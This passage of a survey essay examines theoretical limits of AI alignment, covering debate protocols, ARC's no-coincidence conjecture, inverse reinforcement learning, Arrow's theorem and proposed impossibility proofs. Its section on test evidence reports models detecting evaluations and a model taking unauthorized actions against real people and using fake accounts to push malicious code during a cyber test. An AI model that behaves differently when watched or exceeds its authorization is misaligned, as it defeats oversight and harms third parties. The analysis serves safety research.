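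Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To win, Bob must choose a range that does contain one, and keep doing so as Alice subdivides it, which amounts to factoring x. If Bob guesses wrong, Alice's remaining claims are all true.

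With unlimited computing power, Bob would simply find the factor, so the 2018 theorem is unaffected. The example shows that it says little about debaters with limited power. (The example itself is conditional, since it works only if factoring is hard.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and Alice gains if she was right about the direction and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to Bob's error.

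Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she would need to know something about which part is false.

The main theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every question that comes up receives a certain average reward, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward close to what the share of correct answers earns. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a bounded factor.

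The first promise holds only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the claim requires overturning at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead depends on all of its q parts being true, ρ is q. The protocol rejects a true claim if every argument for it is too unstable, so some correct answers will never win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

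The bounded factor can also be huge. With q parts at each level, d levels and inputs of length n, Bob's strategy may take on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² steps, each of which may involve running Alice's strategy. The allowed error η must be smaller than Alice's honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). For ten parts, five levels and ρ = 4, the number of steps is more than 10^18 times n, whereas the full argument has only 100,000 smallest parts. The theorem guarantees a saving only for very large arguments in which ρ is less than about √q.

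An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's authors. The corrected theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture about computation, but it assumes that people judge the final questions correctly and that training produces debaters who play nearly as well as they can. It covers only the answers that debaters give, not what an AI system trained this way would do in other situations.

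### A conjecture about explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to predict rare failures. Its programme depends partly on a conjecture it formulated in 2023 and published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if a mathematical statement would be an outrageous coincidence without a reason behind it, then it is either false or true for a reason.

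ARC's version is about reversible circuits, which have as many output bits as input bits and never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit on 3n bits has the special property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs ending in ten zeros, and a typical circuit would turn about 1,024 of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like random strings, the chance of getting none would be about 10^−445.

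The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a program can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the checker accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

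The checker may therefore wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. A version that required it to reject all such circuits would imply, implausibly, that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. Many theoretical computer scientists think even ARC's weaker version is false.

But disproving the conjecture would be extremely difficult. If P equals NP, a program can test for the property directly in polynomial time, without any explanation. The conjecture would then be true, provided the property is as rare as it seems, so refuting it would prove that P differs from NP. Jacob Hilton of ARC considers this rarity very likely because it follows from the much stronger conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. He thinks ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if the property turned out not to be that rare.

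*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

ARC hopes to apply the conjecture to networks that never do something catastrophic on any of an enormous number of inputs. If this isn't luck, there should be a reason for it, which developers could demand to see before trusting the network. ARC describes its belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the programme. But the conjecture concerns random circuits, and trained networks are far from random. A proof of the conjecture would also establish only that explanations exist. Finding one might still take exponential time, so the proof wouldn't give developers a practical way to check their systems.

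## Results on inferring values from behaviour

A better algorithm or a bigger computer may make a task feasible that takes too much computation today, but neither helps when the evidence fits several answers equally well. An AI system faces this problem if it must infer what people want from their behaviour, and people face a similar one when predicting what an AI system will do from its test results.

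### One choice, three explanations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its actions. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The inference also depends on how well the agent pursues its goal, since a bad chess player's moves don't show a wish to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what one can infer without knowing in advance how well the agent pursues its goal. They split behaviour into a goal and a planner, a function that turns any goal into a choice of action for every situation.

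Suppose a café offers Anna cake or fruit every evening, and she always takes the cake. Here are three ways to split her behaviour:

| Explanation | Goal | Planner | What an AI would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Fruit |
| Indifferent | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Picks cake whatever the goal is | Either |

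All three predict cake every evening, so watching Anna for longer can't distinguish between them. Watching her in new situations doesn't help either. Suppose she chooses fruit whenever the café takes her order in the morning. The rational explanation still fits if it assigns the reward of 1 to fruit in the morning and to cake in the evening, though most people would conclude that she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation in the evening.

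Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner (a rule that turns goals into behaviour) produces that behaviour when given that goal. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the observed behaviour. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

An AI that doesn't know Anna's values might always serve her cake. If rewards range from −1 to 1, and her true values are −1 for cake and 1 for fruit, it earns two points less each evening than it would by serving fruit, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits the average loss to one point an evening, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

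### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. It fails for the following reason:

1. Applying the planner to the goal gives the behaviour. Any program that describes a goal and a planner therefore becomes a description of the behaviour with one short extra instruction, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description.
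2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. All three explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.

If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions take at most 200, every explanation takes at least 999,800 bits, and these three take at most 1,000,200.

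The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify Anna's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Suppose these details take 1,000 bits beyond the behaviour itself. A rule that halves an explanation's credibility for every extra bit would then favour the three crude explanations by a factor of roughly 2^1000. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

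Their result about opposite goals doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable explanation and have the planner reverse them back, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and differs in length by only a few bits. A difference of ten bits would still favour one explanation by a factor of about 1,000, but which one it favours can depend on the programming language, as with other measures based on program length. The theorems therefore apply only to languages in which the simple conversions above are short.

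### Which assumptions are enough

The three explanations of Anna's behaviour will always make the same predictions, so if an AI starts with the wrong assumption about her planner, no observation will correct it. One reply is that all induction needs assumptions, since no number of past sunrises logically implies another. But observation can correct a false theory about the sun, because the theory will eventually make a false prediction.

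People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and consider their theorem "no reason for despair". Asking Anna what she wants also requires such an assumption, because speech is behaviour too, and an anti-rational Anna would say the opposite of what she wants. But assuming that people mostly mean what they say is much weaker than assuming that they always act in their own interest.

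The theorem shows that observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations are not enough for an AI to infer values, but it doesn't show how much more the AI would need. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact answers for several standard models of human choice.

In the noisy-rational model, people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences, and β measures how consistent the person is. If cake is worth one point more than fruit to Anna and β is 1, she picks cake 73% of the time. A program can calculate the one-point difference from that frequency and β.

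Real people don't follow this formula, but Skalse and Abate prove that a program based on it still identifies the best action in every situation if people take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. This condition is also necessary. If Anna is better off with fruit but takes cake on 70% of evenings, the program infers that cake is better for her. Developers of language models often use a similar formula to learn from people's choices between two answers. If raters reliably prefer flattery to accuracy, the system learns to rate flattery higher.

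A model that assumes perfect rationality cannot treat any choice as a mistake. If Anna absent-mindedly takes fruit instead of cake one evening in a thousand, the model implies that she values the two equally.

Both models also require the program to know how much Anna discounts the future and what her actions lead to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected small errors about either to do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even arbitrarily small errors can lead the program to infer a completely wrong goal.

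Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so that a point in the next step is worth 0.99 points now. One possible goal gives 990 points for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A visit is then worth 990 − 990 = 0 points, so the program can't distinguish this goal from one in which the room doesn't matter, and it may infer either. But if Anna's true factor is 0.98, the first goal makes every visit worth 990 − 980 = 10 points. If nothing else is worth more than a point or two, an AI pursuing that goal for her would keep sending her into the room. With larger rewards, the same construction works for arbitrarily small differences in the discount factor.

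Errors in the observations can also matter. If Anna picks cake 50.1% of the time, a tiny sampling error can reverse her inferred preference. This mistake is harmless if she hardly cares what she gets, but a person who cares a lot and chooses very erratically would look the same.

These are worst-case results, and assumptions about the goal can remove some of the bad cases. For instance, if only one event carries reward, an error in the discount factor may do no harm. But it is hard to find a restriction that doesn't also exclude what people really want. Skalse and Abate think it may be "prohibitively difficult" to guarantee accurate inferences about real people by this method. They suggest combining the method with other sources of data.

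### What tests show about an AI system

Developers who test an AI system are also drawing conclusions from behaviour. Suppose one system behaves well on every input, and another gives the same responses on every test but does something harmful on some other input or after a certain date. One can describe such a pair for any finite set of tests, so passing the tests never proves that a system is aligned.

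Tests can still provide statistical evidence. If a system handles 10,000 randomly chosen requests from ordinary use without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of such requests. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion requests, they would need about three billion tests without a failure. Both calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may be false if it can recognize a test.

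There is now evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. A misaligned system that recognized a test would have a reason to pass it. Suppose developers initially think a system is 90% likely to be aligned, and an aligned system passes each test with probability 99%. If a misaligned system passes each test with probability 50%, ten passes raise their confidence to 99.99%. If it recognizes the tests and passes each with probability 95%, ten passes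 raise their confidence only to 93%.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators looked at signals inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, these signals connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

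In July 2026 the UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

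Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being evaluated, and their good behaviour fits both explanations.

### Evidence from inside the system and from its training

Developers can examine an AI system's internals much more thoroughly than anyone can examine Anna's brain. If two systems respond differently to the same input, something in their weights, code or stored data must differ. A developer with full access and unlimited computing power could therefore work out how a system would respond to any input. The limits of testing thus come from access and from the amount of computation needed, which can be more than is feasible. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds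 even when the behaviour is completely known. It applies to AI systems too, but a developer who knew that every response was acceptable wouldn't need to know the system's goal.

Evidence from inside a model can already distinguish between some explanations that fit the same behaviour. A model that takes a destructive action may not realize the action is wrong, or it may realize this and continue. According to *claude fable 5*, a copy of an Anthropic safety report, interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 was aware that such actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

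But researchers have to decide what an internal signal means, usually by finding one that matches the answers in cases where they already know them. The signal may stand for something else in cases unlike those.

A system's training history provides another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It bases this on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the current models were trained, and the results of alignment tests. Each argument alone rates such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they don't share the same weakness. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often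 than Anthropic believes, which could undermine both the current tests and the apparently good record of earlier models. Training has a similar weakness, because a system that wants to help and one that only wants a high score can earn the same reward.

Outsiders have also had limited means of checking this evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

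### Combining many people's values

Even if an AI system knew exactly what each person wanted, it might have to serve people who want different things. Suppose three people rank what a chatbot should do when a user asks about a dangerous sport. The chatbot can refuse to answer, answer with a warning, or answer without one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
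| Chloe | Warn | Answer | Refuse |
| Dan | Answer | Refuse | Warn |

Two of the three prefer refusing over warning, two prefer warning over just answering, and two prefer just answering over refusing, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a flaw of majority voting. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

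- It gives a consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group ranking.

A points system, for example, breaks the third condition. Suppose it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Three people rank the options refuse, warn, answer, and two rank them warn, answer, refuse. Warning wins by seven points to six. If the last two people move "answer" to the bottom of their lists, refusing wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about whether refusing is better than warning.

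Arrow's theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and no amount of computing power can overcome it. However, it applies to parliaments and committees as much as to AI systems, and it matters only if alignment requires a group ranking that meets all four conditions. An AI that follows one user's instructions within fixed limits doesn't need to produce such a ranking.

Relaxing the conditions can remove the impossibility. The first condition requires the rule to handle every combination of rankings, but some combinations may never occur. If the options lie on a line from most to least cautious, and each person prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. In the example, Dan doesn't fit this pattern because he ranks the middle option last.

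Another way out is to use strengths of preference. Suppose each person scores the options from 0 to 10, and the group ranking follows the totals:

| | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Dan | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 13 |

The circle disappears, and warning wins. With scores in place of rankings, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.

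But adding scores works only if a point means the same for everyone. If Dan's preferences are really twice as strong as his scores suggest, the totals become 22, 19 and 23, and just answering wins. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that using strengths of preference doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the rule can compare those strengths between people. Giving everyone's best option 10 and worst option 0 doesn't solve the problem, because adding a terrible fourth option would compress the other options' scores and could change the order of their totals.

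Behaviour doesn't reveal how to compare one person's rewards with another's. Doubling all of Dan's rewards doesn't change which actions are best for him, so Armstrong and Mindermann call this ambiguity "unproblematic" for a single person. But when an AI adds up several people's rewards, the scale used for each person can change which action it chooses. The noisy-rational model does produce a scale, but only by assuming how consistent each person is. If an AI using this model assumes that Ben and Dan are equally consistent when Dan is more erratic, it will interpret his erratic choices as a sign that he cares less.

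## What could prove that alignment is hard for every method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, has said that "impossible" can refer either to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or to "I can't see any way to do that", and that he has only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy (2022) quotes him in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, but wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. The theorems about undecidability, complexity and inferring values are proofs of that kind, but none of them covers every way of building an AI system.

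### What the theorem would have to state

The sorting bound applies to every method and is defined for a specific problem, model of computation, resource and set of inputs. A lower bound for alignment would need similar definitions, which are harder to give.

A proof that alignment is hard for every method would first need a formal definition of alignment that people accept. Yampolskiy lists more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. In one of the few formal ones, by Worley, an AI is aligned with a person if, whenever the person likes option y at least as much as option x, the AI does too. But an AI that is indifferent to everything meets this condition, while one that slightly prefers blue ink violates it if the person doesn't care about the colour. A theorem about this definition would therefore reveal little about the systems people worry about.

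The definition must also state in advance what counts as aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. Later, a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same help becomes dangerous. If "aligned" means that nothing bad ever follows from what a system does, no method can guarantee alignment, but no human chemist could meet that standard either. Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI more narrowly, as one that is trying to do what people want. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he objects to defining it as one that produces good outcomes when people run it.

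A hardness proof also needs a quantity that grows, because for any single aligned system there is a program that prints it. This quantity could be the system's size, or the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. It isn't obvious that alignment gets harder as this quantity increases. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether superhuman AIs will be easier or harder to align. The bound would also need explicit constants, since a bound that only takes effect at astronomical sizes doesn't apply to any system that people will build.

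The resource could be computing steps, hours of research or the number of human judgements. It could also be the extra resources an aligned system needs compared with an equally capable one built without regard to alignment. Christiano calls an aligned system competitive if it needs few extra resources, and he considers this essential. Showing that aligned systems are rare among all programs isn't enough to prove that alignment is hard. Christiano points out that programs that do your taxes are also rare, yet people write them.

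A proof that alignment is hard for every method must cover redesigning the system, getting help from AI, and choosing which of many equally capable systems to build. A theorem about every program that runs for at most T steps covers help from AI, because an AI is a program, but a theorem about hours of human work does not, since one researcher might direct thousands of AI agents.

Finally, someone has to show that the theorem's mathematical objects correspond to real systems. If the theorem is about networks with arbitrary weights, for example, its conclusion may not hold for the networks that training produces.

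### "Every checker" and "every method"

Three statements about the difficulty of alignment sound similar but differ greatly in strength:

1. For every checker, there is some system that it fails to judge correctly.
2. There is some system that every checker fails to judge correctly.
3. Every method fails to produce an aligned system with a given level of capability.

Undecidability proves the first statement, and NP-hardness proves it for fast checkers if P differs from NP. The second is false if any program counts as a checker, since for any given system some trivial checker gives the right answer, but restricted versions can be true. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 paper by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But developers can avoid building those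 models. Only the third statement would show that alignment is hard for every method.

Even a very poor checker could make the third statement false. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate systems with the desired capability is aligned. Suppose also that a checker approves only 1% of the aligned systems, returns "unknown" for the other 99%, and never approves a misaligned one. Developers would then have to try about 100,000 candidates on average to get one approved. That might be far too many to try, but the number follows from the two rates assumed here, not from the existence of systems that the checker can't judge.

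Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper deciding which programs may run needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It doesn't have to classify every program. For a developer who needs one good system, a list with one entry is enough.

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gives a general argument against universal claims about AI. Any claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust a universal claim that has no proof, but it isn't evidence against a proved one. The sorting bound, for example, covers infinitely many methods and has no exceptions.

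We can test a proposed proof that powerful AI cannot be aligned by applying its reasoning to cases where alignment or control is possible. Yudkowsky notes that a claim about every possible mind also covers human beings, "some of whom are nice". Yampolskiy concedes that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and safe. The proof must therefore rely on some property that kind people and tic-tac-toe programs lack. If the same reasoning would apply to them, the proof contains a mistake. Deolalikar's proposed proof that P differs from NP had to contain a mistake for a similar reason, since its reasoning also applied to an easy problem.

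### Either no such system exists or P differs from NP

Suppose we define a system as aligned if no input of up to, say, a million bits makes it misbehave. Suppose also that fast programs can recognize misbehaviour and check whether a system is capable enough. Could anyone prove, without relying on a conjecture, that no efficient method finds a system that is both aligned and capable?

If P equals NP, an efficient method finds one whenever one of manageable size exists:

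1. The question of whether some input makes a given system misbehave is in NP, because the input itself is easily checked evidence. If P equals NP, a fast program can answer it, so there is a fast checker for alignment.
2. The question of whether the first k bits of a system's description can be completed to give an aligned and capable system is now in NP too, because the checker can verify the completed description.
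3. A program can therefore find the description one bit at a time. It tries 0 for the next bit, asks whether a completion exists, and switches to 1 if the answer is no.

An unconditional proof that no efficient method works must therefore show either that no aligned system of that size and capability exists or that P differs from NP. In the second case, all the known barriers to separating P from NP apply.

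Some theorems show that no system can meet a certain demand. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues. If an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones. No amount of effort can overcome this limit, but it also applies to a human locksmith. Like Arrow's theorem, the result shows that people have asked for incompatible things and must give up one of them.

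The argument about P and NP fails if only people can recognize misbehaviour. Human judgement then works like an oracle, and P = NP doesn't help with questions about an arbitrary oracle. In that case, it may be possible to prove an unconditional lower bound on how many times a method must ask for human judgement.

### How the candidates compare

The table compares six kinds of result that researchers have offered, or could offer, as proof that alignment is hard.

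| Kind of result | Effort it covers | What it rules out | How developers could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Unlimited | A checker that is right about every program | Write a program together with a proof |
| NP-hardness | Polynomial time, if P differs from NP | A fast checker for every network | Build networks that are easier to check |
| Bound that relies on cryptography | Polynomial time, if certain codes are secure | Filters or inspections that work on specially constructed models | Build other models |
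| Indistinguishability | Unlimited | Telling two systems apart from certain evidence | Collect other evidence, or rarely produce the bad system |
| Barrier against a family of methods | Often unlimited | Success with that family | Use a different method |
| No-go theorem from physical law | Unlimited | Every physical device of some kind | Impossible, if the law holds and applies |

An undecidability proof holds however much effort is spent, but it only rules out a method that judges every program correctly. Partial checks can still be useful. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) notes that a Microsoft project called Terminator had good success in finding programs that might hang. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives a similar limit on reasoning. For any checker, there is some truth that it cannot verify. The paper acknowledges that people have similar limits, so the theorem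 isn't specific to AI.

Some complexity results don't depend on the assumption that P differs from NP. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* mentions a 2026 result by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin about a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. The space hierarchy theorem shows that no polynomial-time method can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, so this hardness is unconditional. But this is still a worst-case result, and particular networks of this type may be easier to verify.

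An indistinguishability result can set an exact limit on how well anyone can judge whether a system is aligned. Suppose a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of system give to any set of test results. Every way of judging from those results is then wrong with probability at least (1 − δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, even the best judge is wrong 45% of the time. More computing power doesn't reduce this error, because the test results don't contain the information needed. The result doesn't limit how often training can produce aligned systems. If a better training method produced them 99% of the time, a judge who always answered "aligned" would be wrong only 1% of the time.

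*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) gives a result about a family of methods that companies use. These methods combine training that makes bad outputs less likely, but never reduces their probability to zero, with filters that have limited computing power. In one theoretical framework, by Wolf and colleagues, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a probability above zero. A system that can physically choose only from a list of approved actions is outside this family.

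A no-go theorem based on physical law would come closest to covering every method, because an inventor cannot escape such a law by changing the design. *No-Go Theorems* (2013) cites thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual-motion machines, and relativity, which rules out communication faster than light. Physical law also limits some kinds of oversight. A signal between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes each way, so nobody on Earth can approve each action of a robot there within a second. But no known law distinguishes aligned systems from misaligned ones. Both could run on the same chips and use the same amount of energy.

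### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

A theorem can be valid and still mislead people for decades because of one of its premises. The best-known example comes from physics.

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that "hidden variables" missing from the theory give particles definite properties before anyone measures them. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to show this was impossible.

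*Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) explains the problem with an example. An electron has a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. For two directions at right angles, x and y, quantum mechanics also has a quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two spins. It is measured along the diagonal between x and y, and the result is always +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.41).

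Suppose each electron already has a definite value for all three quantities. The values for x and y are each +1 or −1, so they add up to −2, 0 or 2, never √2 or −√2. If the value of the sum must equal the sum of the values, then hidden variables are impossible.

But quantum mechanics requires this only for averages. If physicists prepare many electrons with spin +1 along x, the average is 1 along x and 0 along y. Along the diagonal, about 85% of the measurements give 1.41 and 15% give −1.41, so the average is 1, the sum of the other two averages. The values don't have to add up for each electron, and no experiment could check whether they do, because nobody can measure an electron's spin along x and y at the same time.

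Von Neumann had assumed that averages add up for every collection of particles, including hypothetical collections in which all the particles have the same hidden values, so that each average is the value itself. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the gap in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variables theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Even so, two physicists still called von Neumann's proof "rather decisive" in 1963, three years before John Bell published the same objection as Hermann.

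Historians disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that the proof was only meant to exclude hidden variables that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack (2018) reply in *Homer nodded* that von Neumann blamed the wrong premises for the contradiction and overlooked the one physicists could easily give up. Both sides accept that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the proof doesn't exclude every hidden-variables theory.

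*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) argues that a no-go theorem shows a conflict between a goal and a set of physical assumptions, expressed in a particular mathematical form within a particular theoretical framework. The theorem doesn't show whether to give up the goal, the assumptions, the mathematical form or the framework. People tend to give up the goal because it is the one thing nobody has achieved yet.

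The premise that fails may be one that the proof doesn't state. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can be combined with other symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. They stated five conditions, but they also assumed without saying so that the symmetries are described by a structure called a Lie algebra. In the early 1970s three groups combined the two kinds of symmetry nontrivially by using a more general structure, which mathematicians had described in the 1950s. None of the groups' first papers mentioned the theorem. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems, such as this one, are best understood at first as "go theorems", which show researchers what they might change.

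The results about AI can be read in the same way. The containment argument assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and Arrow's theorem assumes that individual preferences come as rankings without strengths. Developers may be able to change either assumption. They can also weaken the goal. *Impossibility proofs* quotes the observation that engineers often keep working on a problem after it has been proved unsolvable, because they can settle for a solution that works well enough. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2016) argues that some striking theorems about quantum mechanics are irrelevant to questions about systems that people can build.

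A no-go theorem becomes more convincing when someone proves its conclusion without its questionable premises. Bell proved a new theorem that required values to add up only for quantities that can be measured together. It still excluded a large class of hidden-variables theories, though not Bohm's, and Bell then questioned one of its premises too.

### Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is unsolvable and that "100% safe AI" is out of reach. *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, presents this as the idea that safe superintelligence is "a mathematical impossibility". Yampolskiy also argues in *On Controllability of AI* that the burden of proof is on those who believe the problem is solvable. That is reasonable advice to companies that want to build a dangerous system, but it leaves the mathematical question open,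 because the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable doesn't prove that it is unsolvable.

*On Controllability of AI* also suggests that one can show AI is uncontrollable "via reduction to the human control problem". To work as a hardness proof, the reduction would have to turn any method for controlling AI into a method for controlling people. But developers choose an AI's design, its training and what it can access, and a method that relies on those choices wouldn't provide a way to control people.

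The standard of 100% safety is a premise too. Yampolskiy defends it by arguing that anything less is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. A constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to a 63% risk over a century, but if the annual risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never reaches 2%. A theorem that rules out perfect safety is consistent with both cases.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to close this gap. It presents five lines of proof that alignment is impossible, each supposedly sufficient on its own, and a theorem that "under general conditions" any impossibility result for perfect safety also holds when small errors are allowed. Those conditions must exclude some ordinary cases, because allowing a small error rate can make a hard problem easy. For example, deciding whether any input makes a network misbehave is NP-hard, but if a network misbehaves on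 more than 0.1% of random inputs, about 3,000 random tests will reveal this with 95% probability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. This is a prediction about a family of methods, not a theorem about all of them. In 2026 MIRI called for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", which makes sense only if a solution may exist. To turn the prediction into a theorem, someone would have to define which methods are "like" present ones and derive the failure from what those methods have in common.

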